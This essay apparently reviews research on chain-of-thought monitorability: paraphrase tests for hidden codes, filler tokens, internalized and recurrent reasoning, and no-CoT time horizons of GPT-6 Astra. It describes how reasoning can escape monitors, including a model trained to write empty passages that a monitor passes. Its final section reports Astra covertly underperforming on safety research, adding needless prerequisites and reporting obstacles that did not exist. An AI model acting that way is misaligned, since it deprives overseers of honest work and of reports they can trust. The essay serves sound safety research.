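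Paraphrasing the traces left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly all the tasks. This is evidence against a code in the wording, but it is weak on most of the tasks, because writing a trace improved accuracy too little for the loss of a code to make much difference. The traces averaged four sentences. Writing one raised accuracy from 28 to 43 percent on algebra problems, but on the other tasks it raised accuracy by less than 5 points or, in one case, lowered it.

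Reasoning models gain far more from their traces, which makes them better subjects. Roger (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword 10,000 correct mathematics traces from the early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7's base model on the original traces and another on the reworded ones. When tested, each copy wrote its own trace without a paraphraser, which avoids the problem of interruptions. The two copies were almost equally accurate.

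In the discussion under the post, Roger estimates the most that a code could have contributed to accuracy. The two copies differed by about 1.4 percentage points. If rewording destroyed at least a fifth of the useful links between formatting and later reasoning, a code could account for at most five times that difference, or about 7 of the more than 50 points that reasoning as a whole added. The estimate assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the share of the code that is lost, which Roger acknowledges may be wrong. For example, a code protected by repetition might lose a fifth of its marks and still work perfectly.

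Anthropic has since used this test on Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anwar and colleagues, who say that no other frontier developer has publicly reported tests to rule out encoded reasoning. Anthropic also devoted a section of the Claude Mythos Preview system card to ruling out encoded content in the model's reasoning. According to *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on the card, training on the original traces and training on reworded ones led to nearly the same accuracy on mathematics tasks, about 86 percent.

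These results make it unlikely that the models depended heavily on fragile formatting codes for mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about other kinds of code or other tasks. A code that survived the rewording would be available to both copies, so both would do well. This is a practical concern because the mild paraphraser in the loan experiments used an adapted version of Roger's prompt and left five of the six codes largely working.

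The base model might also fail to learn the code from either set of traces. The risk is greater with steganographic reasoning, which Schulz and colleagues found harder to learn than steganographic messaging or reasoning in an undisguised code. Failure to learn the code is a less plausible explanation if the copy trained on the original traces performs nearly as well as the model that wrote them. If the original model depended on the code, a copy that hadn't learned it should do clearly worse.

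Changes in style can skew the test in either direction. *Shape of Thought* reports that rewording human-written solutions in a style closer to a model's own made them better training material. Rewording a trace might therefore remove a code while making the trace easier to learn from, and the two effects could cancel out. Rewording it in an unfamiliar style could instead make it harder to learn from, producing a gap even if the trace contained no code.

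### Why rewording cannot reach internalized computation

Paraphrasing changes the trace but not the question. Let $x$ be the question, $T$ the trace and $h(x)$ a result that the network works out in its activations. If the final answer depends only on that result, then

$$A(x, T) = g\big(h(x)\big) = A\big(x, P(T)\big).$$

The reworded text produces new activations, but the network can recompute $h(x)$ from the question, which is still in its context. A model that solved the switch problem by combining pairs of instructions internally would give the same answer however the paraphraser reworded the trace.

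Paraphrasing also has little effect if the model uses the trace only for extra positions at which to compute, because a paraphrase of roughly the same length provides roughly as many positions. Roger discarded traces whose length changed by more than a quarter, which is sensible for a fair comparison but leaves this kind of computation almost unaffected.

Paraphrasing also doesn't help against internalized computation when the model needs its trace for other steps. In the thyroid example, a paraphraser would reword the trace but leave the patient's sex in the record, where it could still influence the diagnosis. Skaf and colleagues point out that a model may internalize the harmful part of its reasoning even while its trace helps with the task.

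The paraphrase test can therefore have the same result for very different models:

| How the model reaches its answer | Expected effect of careful rewording |
|---|---|
| Plain reasoning in the trace | Little or no change |
| A code in formatting or word choice | Accuracy falls |
| A code in the meaning, or one the paraphraser copies | Little or no change |
| A short influence that the trace omits | Little or no change |
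| Internalized computation | Little or no change |

If paraphrasing the trace doesn't change the answer, the answer is less likely to depend on a code that paraphrasing would break. But this result doesn't help distinguish plain reasoning from internalized computation, because we would expect it in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change what the trace states, or shorten or remove it, and see whether the answer changes too.

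## How a transformer computes without writing its steps

A transformer can complete several steps of reasoning before it writes any of them down. Successive layers can each perform a step, and many token positions can work on separate parts of a problem in parallel. The architecture limits how much reasoning the model can do this way, but the limit depends on the kind of problem, and developers can raise it by changing the architecture.

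### One step per layer

The question "What is the capital of the country where the Taj Mahal stands?" takes two lookups, from the Taj Mahal to India and from India to New Delhi. A model that reasons in text would write "India" along the way. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments on models that answer such questions without writing the intermediate step. Early layers tend to work out the intermediate fact, and later layers use it to find the answer, so "India" exists only in the activations.

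The first lookup has to finish in an earlier layer than the second. Suppose a network with 40 layers stores facts about capitals around layer 20 but doesn't arrive at "India" until layer 30. Activations can't move back to an earlier layer within a pass, so the network can't use those facts. In a 2024 study that the survey describes, Biran and colleagues traced many wrong answers to a late first lookup. They could correct such errors by copying late activations into an earlier layer and rerunning the network from there. Writing "India" as a token would also help, because the next pass starts again from the first layer.

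A correct answer doesn't prove that the network did both lookups. Texts about the Louvre mention Paris so often that a model could name the capital of the Louvre's country without retrieving "France". In one set of experiments in the survey, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed shortcuts like this.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids the problem by fine-tuning models on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps. But when they had to combine an invented fact with one from pretraining (for example, that Martin Odersky created the programming language Scala), they did clearly better than chance across 17 kinds of training data. This is good evidence of real two-step reasoning in the activations. Tests with only invented facts can therefore underestimate what a model can do with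 knowledge from pretraining.

### Many positions at once

A network can also spread work across positions. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed this with a puzzle about lists of numbers. The model must say whether any three entries add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. Take the list A = 05, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13. Six full stops between the question and the answer provide enough positions to check every pair:

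| Full stop | Pair | Sum | Entry needed to reach 00 | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | 70 | 30 | no |
| 2 | A + C | 27 | 83 | no |
| 3 | A + D | 18 | 92 | no |
| 4 | B + C | 97 | 13 | yes, D |
| 5 | B + D | 88 | 22 | yes, C |
| 6 | C + D | 35 | 75 | yes, B |

No position depends on another's result, so all six can work at the same time. One layer adds the pairs, the next looks for the missing entry, and the answer position then checks whether any of the six found a match. A longer list requires more full stops but not more layers.

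Pfau and colleagues trained a small four-layer network on such puzzles. With 12 entries in the list, the version with filler tokens got every answer right. The version without filler got 66 percent right, which was close to guessing, even though it had trained for five times as many passes through the data. With only six entries, the network could learn the task with or without filler.

Learning to use the filler was difficult. A network trained only on examples with full stops reached about 71 percent on 14-entry lists, no better than without them. To succeed, it also had to train on written solutions that broke the problem into independent pairs. When the steps in those solutions depended on earlier steps, as in most human reasoning, the network almost never learned to use the full stops. In earlier tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. Pfau and colleagues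 thought current models were unlikely to benefit, but that the architecture did not prevent them from doing so.

### Problems that extra positions cannot solve

Complexity theory describes the limit by treating a calculation as a circuit of simple gates. The circuit's depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from the input to the answer. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates can check whether at least a given number of their inputs are on. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0.

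The switch problem and running totals of remainders are both in this class. The order of the steps doesn't matter in either, so a circuit can count them all at once.

In a shell game, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 leaves the ball in a different place from making the same swaps in reverse order. With four cups or fewer, the moves still break down into a few rounds of counting, but with five they don't. Tracking five objects through arbitrary swaps is "complete" for a class called NC1, which means that any other state-tracking problem in the class can be converted into it (*(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, 2025). If a fixed-depth circuit could do this for games of any length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Complexity theorists widely believe the two differ, but nobody has proved it.

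If they are right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't reliably track five cups through games of every length unless it writes down their positions. It can have the same difficulty following a story in which five people trade coins, or working out what a computer program does to its variables. Planning may also be difficult. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that shallow circuits can't solve a standard mathematical version of planning if widely believed conjectures hold.

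Filler tokens don't remove the limit. They add gates to the circuit without making it deeper, so a transformer with filler still can't solve anything outside TC0. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that, with enough filler, transformers can express everything inside it. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that results of this kind hold up well under changes to the attention mechanism and the width of the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculation for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, illustrates how little extra text adds to depth. With $T$ tokens, the longest unwritten chain has at most

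$$4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

elementary operations, or 4,490 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the amount of text adds only eight.

### What the theory leaves open at practical lengths

The argument about five cups is asymptotic, meaning it concerns games that grow longer without limit, so we can't use it to tell how long a game must be before a particular model has to start writing. The shortcut that solved the switch problem, combining neighbouring instructions, also works for cups because two moves in a row amount to a single rearrangement. Combining pairs takes only ten rounds for 1,000 moves and twenty for a million, so a network with dozens of layers might have enough depth for a very long game.

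Training doesn't necessarily find such a solution. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, transformers needed more layers as sequences got longer, both on a five-object task and on another order-dependent task that theory places inside TC0. The transformers may have been unable to express a fixed-depth solution to the second task, or may have failed to learn one. Either way, they needed written steps sooner than the general theory of TC0 suggests.

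A model can also do well on typical inputs without solving every possible one, which may be enough to succeed at a harmful task. The theory therefore supports monitoring very long serial reasoning, but developers have to measure how much a given model can do before it needs reasoning that long.

### Filler tokens in recent models

Newer models can benefit from filler without special training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 of them for what they call invisible reasoning, which is computation that matters to the answer but leaves no interpretable trace in the output. They look for three signs:

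- Accuracy rises when the prompt includes filler.
- The size of the effect depends on which filler tokens the prompt uses.
- Different models do best with different tokens.

If the tokens helped because of their meaning, we would expect mostly the same tokens to help every model. Differences in which tokens help each model suggest that the effect comes from how each network represents them internally.

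The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating expressions with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. Most of the frontier models were already almost perfect at counting variables, so the main comparison covers the other two tasks. Each model had written reasoning turned off and was given ten solved examples. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 came between each question and its answer. This sequence was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about the answer. The table shows the percent accuracy of eight of the models.

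| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
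| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Asterisks mark models whose interfaces prevented the researchers from inserting the filler themselves, so selection effects may have distorted those results. The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6, the largest, is therefore also the least certain. The paper's abstract apparently excludes it, giving 13 points as the largest improvement. Of the five models not in the table, GPT-5.5 scored above 98 percent on both tasks without filler, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 gained three to four points on multiplication, and GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B did not clearly benefit.

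The choice of filler tokens strongly affected accuracy, sometimes by changing how the model responded rather than its internal computation. When Qwen3-235B did multiplication without solved examples, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered its accuracy, but with ten examples they raised it. For Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or fruits cut multiplication accuracy from about 90 percent to almost zero because the model wrote long answers instead of short ones.

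It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from extra computation on the question. In one setting, the researchers prevented the filler positions from attending to anything before them, and Qwen3-235B still multiplied better with filler than without it. Positions that can't receive information about the question can't compute anything specific to it, so something else must have caused the gain, perhaps a change in how attention was distributed. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports results that better fit extra computation. On questions that require adding two facts, Kimi K2's accuracy rose from 27.3 to 35.6 percent with 50 counting tokens. Filler placed before the question, where it couldn't receive information about the problem, gave no benefit on any of that paper's tasks.

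Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler could help a model pursue a second goal. They told Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product of the two numbers was odd. It did so in 33.5 percent of those cases without filler and 44.5 percent with it, without losing accuracy on the other products. This rule requires very little extra reasoning, since a product is odd only if both numbers are odd. Filler gave no significant gain on harder rules based on remainders after division by 3 or 7. Qwen3-235B went from 0 to 98.8 percent on the odd-product rule, but its multiplication got much worse, which suggests that it had found a shortcut.

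Attempts to strengthen the effect by training mostly failed. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences for certain fillers but no lasting advantage from using them, and supervised fine-tuning didn't transfer the benefit either. In another experiment, the model wrote a passage about one question and then answered a second, and it was penalized if a monitor found anything in the passage relevant to the second question. It learned to write an empty passage and still answered 96.5 percent of the second questions correctly. Replacing the passage with a single random token didn't lower its accuracy, so the passage wasn't carrying any reasoning.

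The researchers acknowledge that their tasks are artificial and that filler helps much less than written reasoning. They studied the internal mechanism and the effects of training in only one model, and they don't claim that filler would let a model evade a monitor during realistic misbehaviour. But the results show that meaningless text can affect what a model computes, even though a monitor would find nothing in it to interpret.

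### Moving written steps into the activations

Developers can teach a network to skip steps that it used to write. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, did this to make models faster. They first trained a model on complete solutions. For 12 × 34, the solution adds 48 and 360 to get 408. They then deleted the first token of the working from the training examples, trained the model on what was left, and continued deleting tokens until only the question and the answer remained. If $x$ is the question, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ the written steps and $y$ the answer, then after $s$ deletions the model minimizes

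$$-\log P_\theta\big(y,\, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x\big).$$

After each deletion, the model has to work out a little more internally, but it can still use the rest of the solution. Deleting tokens twice as quickly worked less well in the experiments.

The method taught GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with 117 million parameters, to multiply nine-digit numbers with 99 percent accuracy and no written working. The full solutions had been about 246 tokens long. The same model got none of these problems right after training on the answers alone, which shows how much the training method matters. The model's success doesn't conflict with the theory, because multiplication is in TC0.

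Internalization can be partial. The gain was smaller on school math word problems, where Mistral 7B solved 38 percent when trained to answer directly, 51 percent after gradual deletion and 68 percent with written reasoning. GPT-2 Small couldn't internalize all the steps for 11-digit multiplication, but its accuracy stayed above 70 percent with some of them removed.

A network that has internalized a procedure may no longer follow the steps it once wrote. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) taught small transformers to track running totals of remainders, and similar states, over 15 to 25 steps. Networks trained only on final answers failed. When the written steps were gradually deleted during training, networks with just four layers often learned to give the right answer without writing any steps. They had too few layers to do one step per layer, so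 they must have learned a more parallel method. At a fixed number of parameters, making the networks wider helped more than making them deeper.

Networks that internalized the steps generalized less well. When Tsilivis and colleagues tested the networks on sequences whose numbers added up to unusual totals, those that wrote every step still did well, but those that had internalized the steps were much less reliable. In the runs the paper plots, accuracy on these sequences fell progressively as more steps disappeared from the trace. Remainders after division by a prime number were also harder to internalize, possibly because a network can split a calculation with remainders after division by 10 into separate ones for 2 and 5, but can't split one for 11 this way.

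If large models behave the same way, internalized reasoning could be least dependable in unfamiliar situations, but so far the evidence comes from small networks and toy problems. Tsilivis and colleagues also found that gradual deletion may be unnecessary, because networks could learn to answer directly from a single mixture of examples with long and short traces, each with a hint about its length. Training data with traces of many lengths might have a similar effect on a language model, but the paper doesn't test this.

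### Architectures with longer unwritten chains

Filler and internalization both use the layers a network already has. Continuous latent reasoning allows longer chains of dependent steps by feeding the final layer's vector back into the network as the next input, in place of a token. Hao and colleagues proposed one such method, COCONUT, in 2024. With 50 layers and 100 vectors fed back this way, a chain could run through 5,000 layers before the model wrote anything.

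Training can also send small corrections back through these vectors, adjusting them directly to be more useful to the next pass. It can't do this with an ordinary model's tokens, because they are sampled. Sheffield and colleagues worry that adjusting the vectors this way would change them in ways that match no concept a human could understand.

Recurrent depth instead increases the computation behind each token by reusing layers. For example, a 40-layer block run four times per token provides 160 layers of serial computation. If the number of runs is fixed, the total depth is too, and long enough problems still require text. If the number of runs can grow with the logarithm of the problem's length, the network is no longer limited to TC0 and can handle the five-cup game.

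In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) give a mathematical construction in which each run of the block replaces one written step. With six runs per token, a model tracking cups would write down only every sixth position. The length of a trace would then be a poor measure of how much serial work the model had done. The construction proves that such a network can exist, but Zhou and Lu haven't tested it on a real model. They suspect that it would be hard to learn from ordinary text, which includes only the positions someone wrote down.

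Some recurrent designs lack this extra power. State-space models, an alternative to transformers, update an internal state as they read each token. Merrill and colleagues prove that common versions, including Mamba, are still limited to TC0 because a shallow circuit can compute all their updates in parallel. Adding a nonlinear step to the update lets a single layer track five objects.

How much computation an architecture hides also depends on whether anyone can read its intermediate states. DiffusionGemma, a relative of Google's Gemma 4 models, writes a block of text by revising all of it over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the serial computation the model can do without writing it down. This limit is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the information passed between rounds is unreadable, but only 1.1 times if it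 is readable.

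## How much current models can do without written reasoning

Researchers switch off a model's written reasoning to test how hard a problem it can solve when it must answer immediately. They call this its *no-CoT capability*.

The test problems range from sudokus to competition mathematics. Researchers put them on one scale by estimating how long each would take a person. A model's *no-CoT time horizon* is how long a person would need for problems that the model solves 50% of the time without written reasoning. A model with a three-minute horizon solves half of the problems that would take a person three minutes, and it answers almost at once.

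### Turning accuracy into minutes

The 2026 paper *Think Fast* assembled a suite of such tests. In September 2026, the same team ran 37 of the suite's benchmarks on GPT-6 Astra and reported the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. The main estimates use the 31 benchmarks in which the model gives only a short answer, which leaves no room for written reasoning. In the other six, the model produces something longer, such as a program.

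The team told Astra not to plan or check anything and to begin its reply with the final answer. They confirmed that it generated essentially no reasoning tokens. They then corrected the scores for lucky guesses, gave each benchmark equal weight and fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the success rate on tasks that take a person time $t$, and $k$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the success rate is one half. The team refitted the curve to thousands of random resamples of the data to see how much $h$ varied.

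For GPT-5.5, this method gives a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from about 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The team had forecast, using data from 2019 to April 2026, that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Going from 7 to 30 minutes in two or three years would mean doubling every 12 to 18 months.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra seems to have passed that forecast within months. The team believes Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Even 8 minutes would exceed the forecast for 2028.

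The table gives the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Chained lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Harder pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
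| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |
| Steganography, encoding | 74 | 75 |
| Steganography, decoding | 92 | 92 |

The chained lookups are the most direct test of serial computation, because each lookup needs the result of the one before. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten. Either it fitted ten dependent steps into its layers or it used a more parallel method, like the small networks that learned to track remainders.

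The steganography scores hardly changed. So, at least when it had to answer immediately, Astra became much better at reasoning in its activations but little better at encoding and decoding hidden content.

Filler tokens helped Astra further on some tasks. Adding 500 counting tokens to the prompt raised its score in competition mathematics by about 12 points and in graduate-level science by about 4. On a small benchmark of strategic scheming, adding ten counting tokens lowered its score by 14 points. The horizon estimates don't include filler, so they may understate what Astra can do internally when it has a long stretch of irrelevant text to compute over.

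### Why the estimates are uncertain

The suite had become too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98 percent on ten benchmarks. Few tasks were long enough for it to fail, and a curve can't show where success drops off without failures. The curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks crosses 50 percent at 2.5 hours, but it is very flat, with $k$ at about 0.28, so a five-point rise in the success rate around the crossing would double that horizon.

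The team therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The table shows how the estimate depends on such choices. The central estimates are medians over the resamples, except in the second row, which gives the value from a single fit.

| Benchmarks included | Central estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
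| The 31 real ones | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| Only those where Astra's success varies | 9.2 minutes | not given |
| Real ones plus one of 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
| Real ones plus three of 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Real ones plus ten of 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

A commenter on the post objected that the invented failures contradict the fitted curve, since adding them changes the estimate so much, and asked what other evidence supported them. The team replied that the curve isn't informative when the model solves nearly everything. They added that Astra does badly on some fairly short tasks, including KenKen and sudoku, so it would be surprising if it could do 32 hours' worth of work without written reasoning. That seems right for the longest tasks, but it doesn't determine how many imaginary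 benchmarks to add. Depending on that number, the estimate ranges from about an hour and a half to about a quarter of an hour.

The horizon at 80 percent success is much less sensitive to these choices. It is 1 minute with the real benchmarks alone and 1.5 minutes with the ten hypothetical ones. This shorter horizon may be more relevant if a model needs to be reliable because one failed attempt would expose it.

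The average also hides large differences between tasks. Sixteen benchmarks gave usable horizons of their own, ranging from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a test of monitoring another agent's actions. Most were far below the pooled 2.5 hours. But those sixteen exclude the benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered, so their typical value is probably too low.

GPT-5.5's interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes covers the whole range proposed for Astra, so the two horizons alone don't establish that Astra improved on GPT-5.5. The scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. Astra had a new system prompt designed to make it answer immediately, but the team doesn't think this distorted the comparison.

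### The UK AI Security Institute's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a separate estimate using only mathematics, which *Think Fast* cites as 30 minutes for Astra. In December 2026, AISI published a larger report on monitorability. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of that report, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes.

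These figures are close to the *Think Fast* suite's result for competition mathematics, which is 24 minutes with an interval from 17 to 41. The two groups' agreement doesn't extend to other subjects. Astra's horizon is about 90 seconds on sudoku and 28 seconds on crosswords, and neither group has measured a horizon for planning an escape or sabotage.

A model's measured horizon also depends on whom AISI timed. A strong competition student might solve in 40 minutes a problem that would take most adults all day, so the same model would have a longer horizon if AISI had timed typical adults.

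*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks other properties that monitoring depends on, across AISI's pre-release tests of models. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In one test, AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models do this better than earlier ones but struggle to keep it up over traces of tens of thousands of words. A model could have this ability but be unable to solve problems without a trace, or the reverse.

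### What OpenAI found across a model's development

Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI measured these two abilities in a November 2026 study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. They call the second one CoT controllability, which is how often a model can follow an instruction about what its trace may contain or how it is written.

Pretraining affects no-CoT capability. Developers measure progress in pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

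$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI post by Pachocki, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to more than 45 percent.

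The OpenAI study found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a written chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of this correlation and argues that every frontier developer should publish it for its own models. A plausible explanation is that pretraining trains a network to reason without writing out the steps. Human texts often state a result without the working, and the network can predict that result well only by computing it in its activations.

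If so, models can get better at working without written reasoning even if nobody puts pressure on their reasoning traces. Lower perplexity makes models better at nearly everything, so developers can't easily give it up to protect monitoring.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that perplexity is a flawed measure because it reflects only pretraining and varies with the dataset and the way text is split into tokens. He reads OpenAI's chart as showing that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured perplexity may have produced the shape of the chart. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

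Some architectural changes also improve silent reasoning, as the serial argument would predict for any change that adds layers of computation per token.

Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability, a model's ability to control its reasoning trace. The reinforcement learning result is surprising because a March 2026 study by OpenAI and academic partners found the opposite. The study reported that models struggled to control their traces even when told they were being monitored, and that further training made them worse at it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers cut controllability by more than a factor of ten.

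The results are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Learning to solve mathematics problems might weaken a model's tendency to follow instructions in its trace, while learning other tasks might strengthen it. In any case, the reassuring result from March doesn't hold for Astra, which followed instructions about its trace in 60.9 percent of tests with traces of around 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

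OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability shows how much reasoning a model could leave out of its trace, but not how much it does leave out. Controllability tests check whether a model can follow specific instructions, such as answering a genetics question without the word "chromosome". A model could do well on these and still write down a plan to cheat. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their traces were reportedly no better at evading a monitor. Conversely, a short influence, such as the patient's sex in the thyroid example, can escape a monitor even if the model has a short horizon and little control.

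Developers have some choice about how hard their models are to monitor. According to Инк's summary, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with a long reasoning trace can sometimes match a larger one with a short trace. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation and takes longer to answer, which becomes expensive over millions of requests.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

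At the start of September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning that it repeats layers. 智东西's *突发：OpenAI Astra模型被曝安全风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, cites insiders who said the technique improves performance and lowers costs but makes abnormal behaviour harder to observe. It also quotes a developer's estimate that a recurrent model with 7.25 trillion parameters could match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. If that estimate is even roughly right, other companies have a strong commercial reason to copy the technique.

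Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have touched one of the AI industry's few red lines. People reacted this way partly because of the technique's reputation. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it with the "neuralese recurrence" in the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems pass thoughts back to themselves as vectors and escape human monitoring.

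OpenAI says Astra uses the technique only to a limited extent. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, the company said that Astra's trace would remain readable and that it had no plans to move entirely to hidden reasoning. Pachocki wrote that he wanted to "prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", as quoted by TNW (2026). His statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's supports the claim of limited use.

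The main critics worried less about Astra than about where the technique could lead. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, fears developers will scale it up until all or nearly all of a model's reasoning is hidden from humans. His colleague Buck Shlegeris warns that OpenAI could greatly increase the amount of recurrence and end monitorability. *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news report from Mynet, gives both views and adds that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reportedly discussed the technique too. Mowshowitz thinks legislation may be needed to prevent a race to the bottom.

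OpenAI and these critics could both be right, because a factor of two today could become a factor of fifty in a few years. They disagree about whether anything will stop OpenAI from going further. Tech Brew quotes OpenAI as calling the preservation of CoT monitoring "a core goal", but the company hasn't announced a limit on depth that outsiders could check. Pachocki says the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing", partly because models have become better at manipulating how they put their thoughts into words.

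The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. TNW points out that people on both sides of the argument signed it. Korbak, who was among the first to warn about silent reasoning, also co-wrote the November study, which found that some architectural changes improve it. He did that work while at OpenAI.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much recurrence contributed to Astra's longer horizon. *Think Fast* reports much higher scores on tasks that require serial reasoning, which extra depth should produce. But Astra also seems to have a better base model, and better pretraining could teach a network to use its existing layers more efficiently. Separating the two effects would require training the same model with and without the repeated layers.

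### Silent reasoning and hidden motives

Tests of no-CoT capability tell the model to answer immediately, so a model that reasons silently in these tests is following instructions, not hiding its reasoning. Hiding requires both the ability to reason silently and a reason to keep something from the monitor, and there is much less evidence that models have such a reason.

In its system card for Astra, OpenAI says that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them. It has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning, and it found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI's tests of omission also relied on explicit instructions, and 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI's report gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

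A case from OpenAI's research shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report that Astra added unnecessary prerequisites to safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. To test this, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks with different descriptions. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as capabilities research.

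In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed Astra underperforming, the trace contained no obvious decision to do so, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggested that Astra may treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing openly, which fits the brief ethical doubts that sometimes appeared in the trace. The decision to do less could be short enough to need no written reasoning. Its absence from the trace therefore doesn't show deliberate concealment, but the monitor misses the decision whether or not it was concealed.

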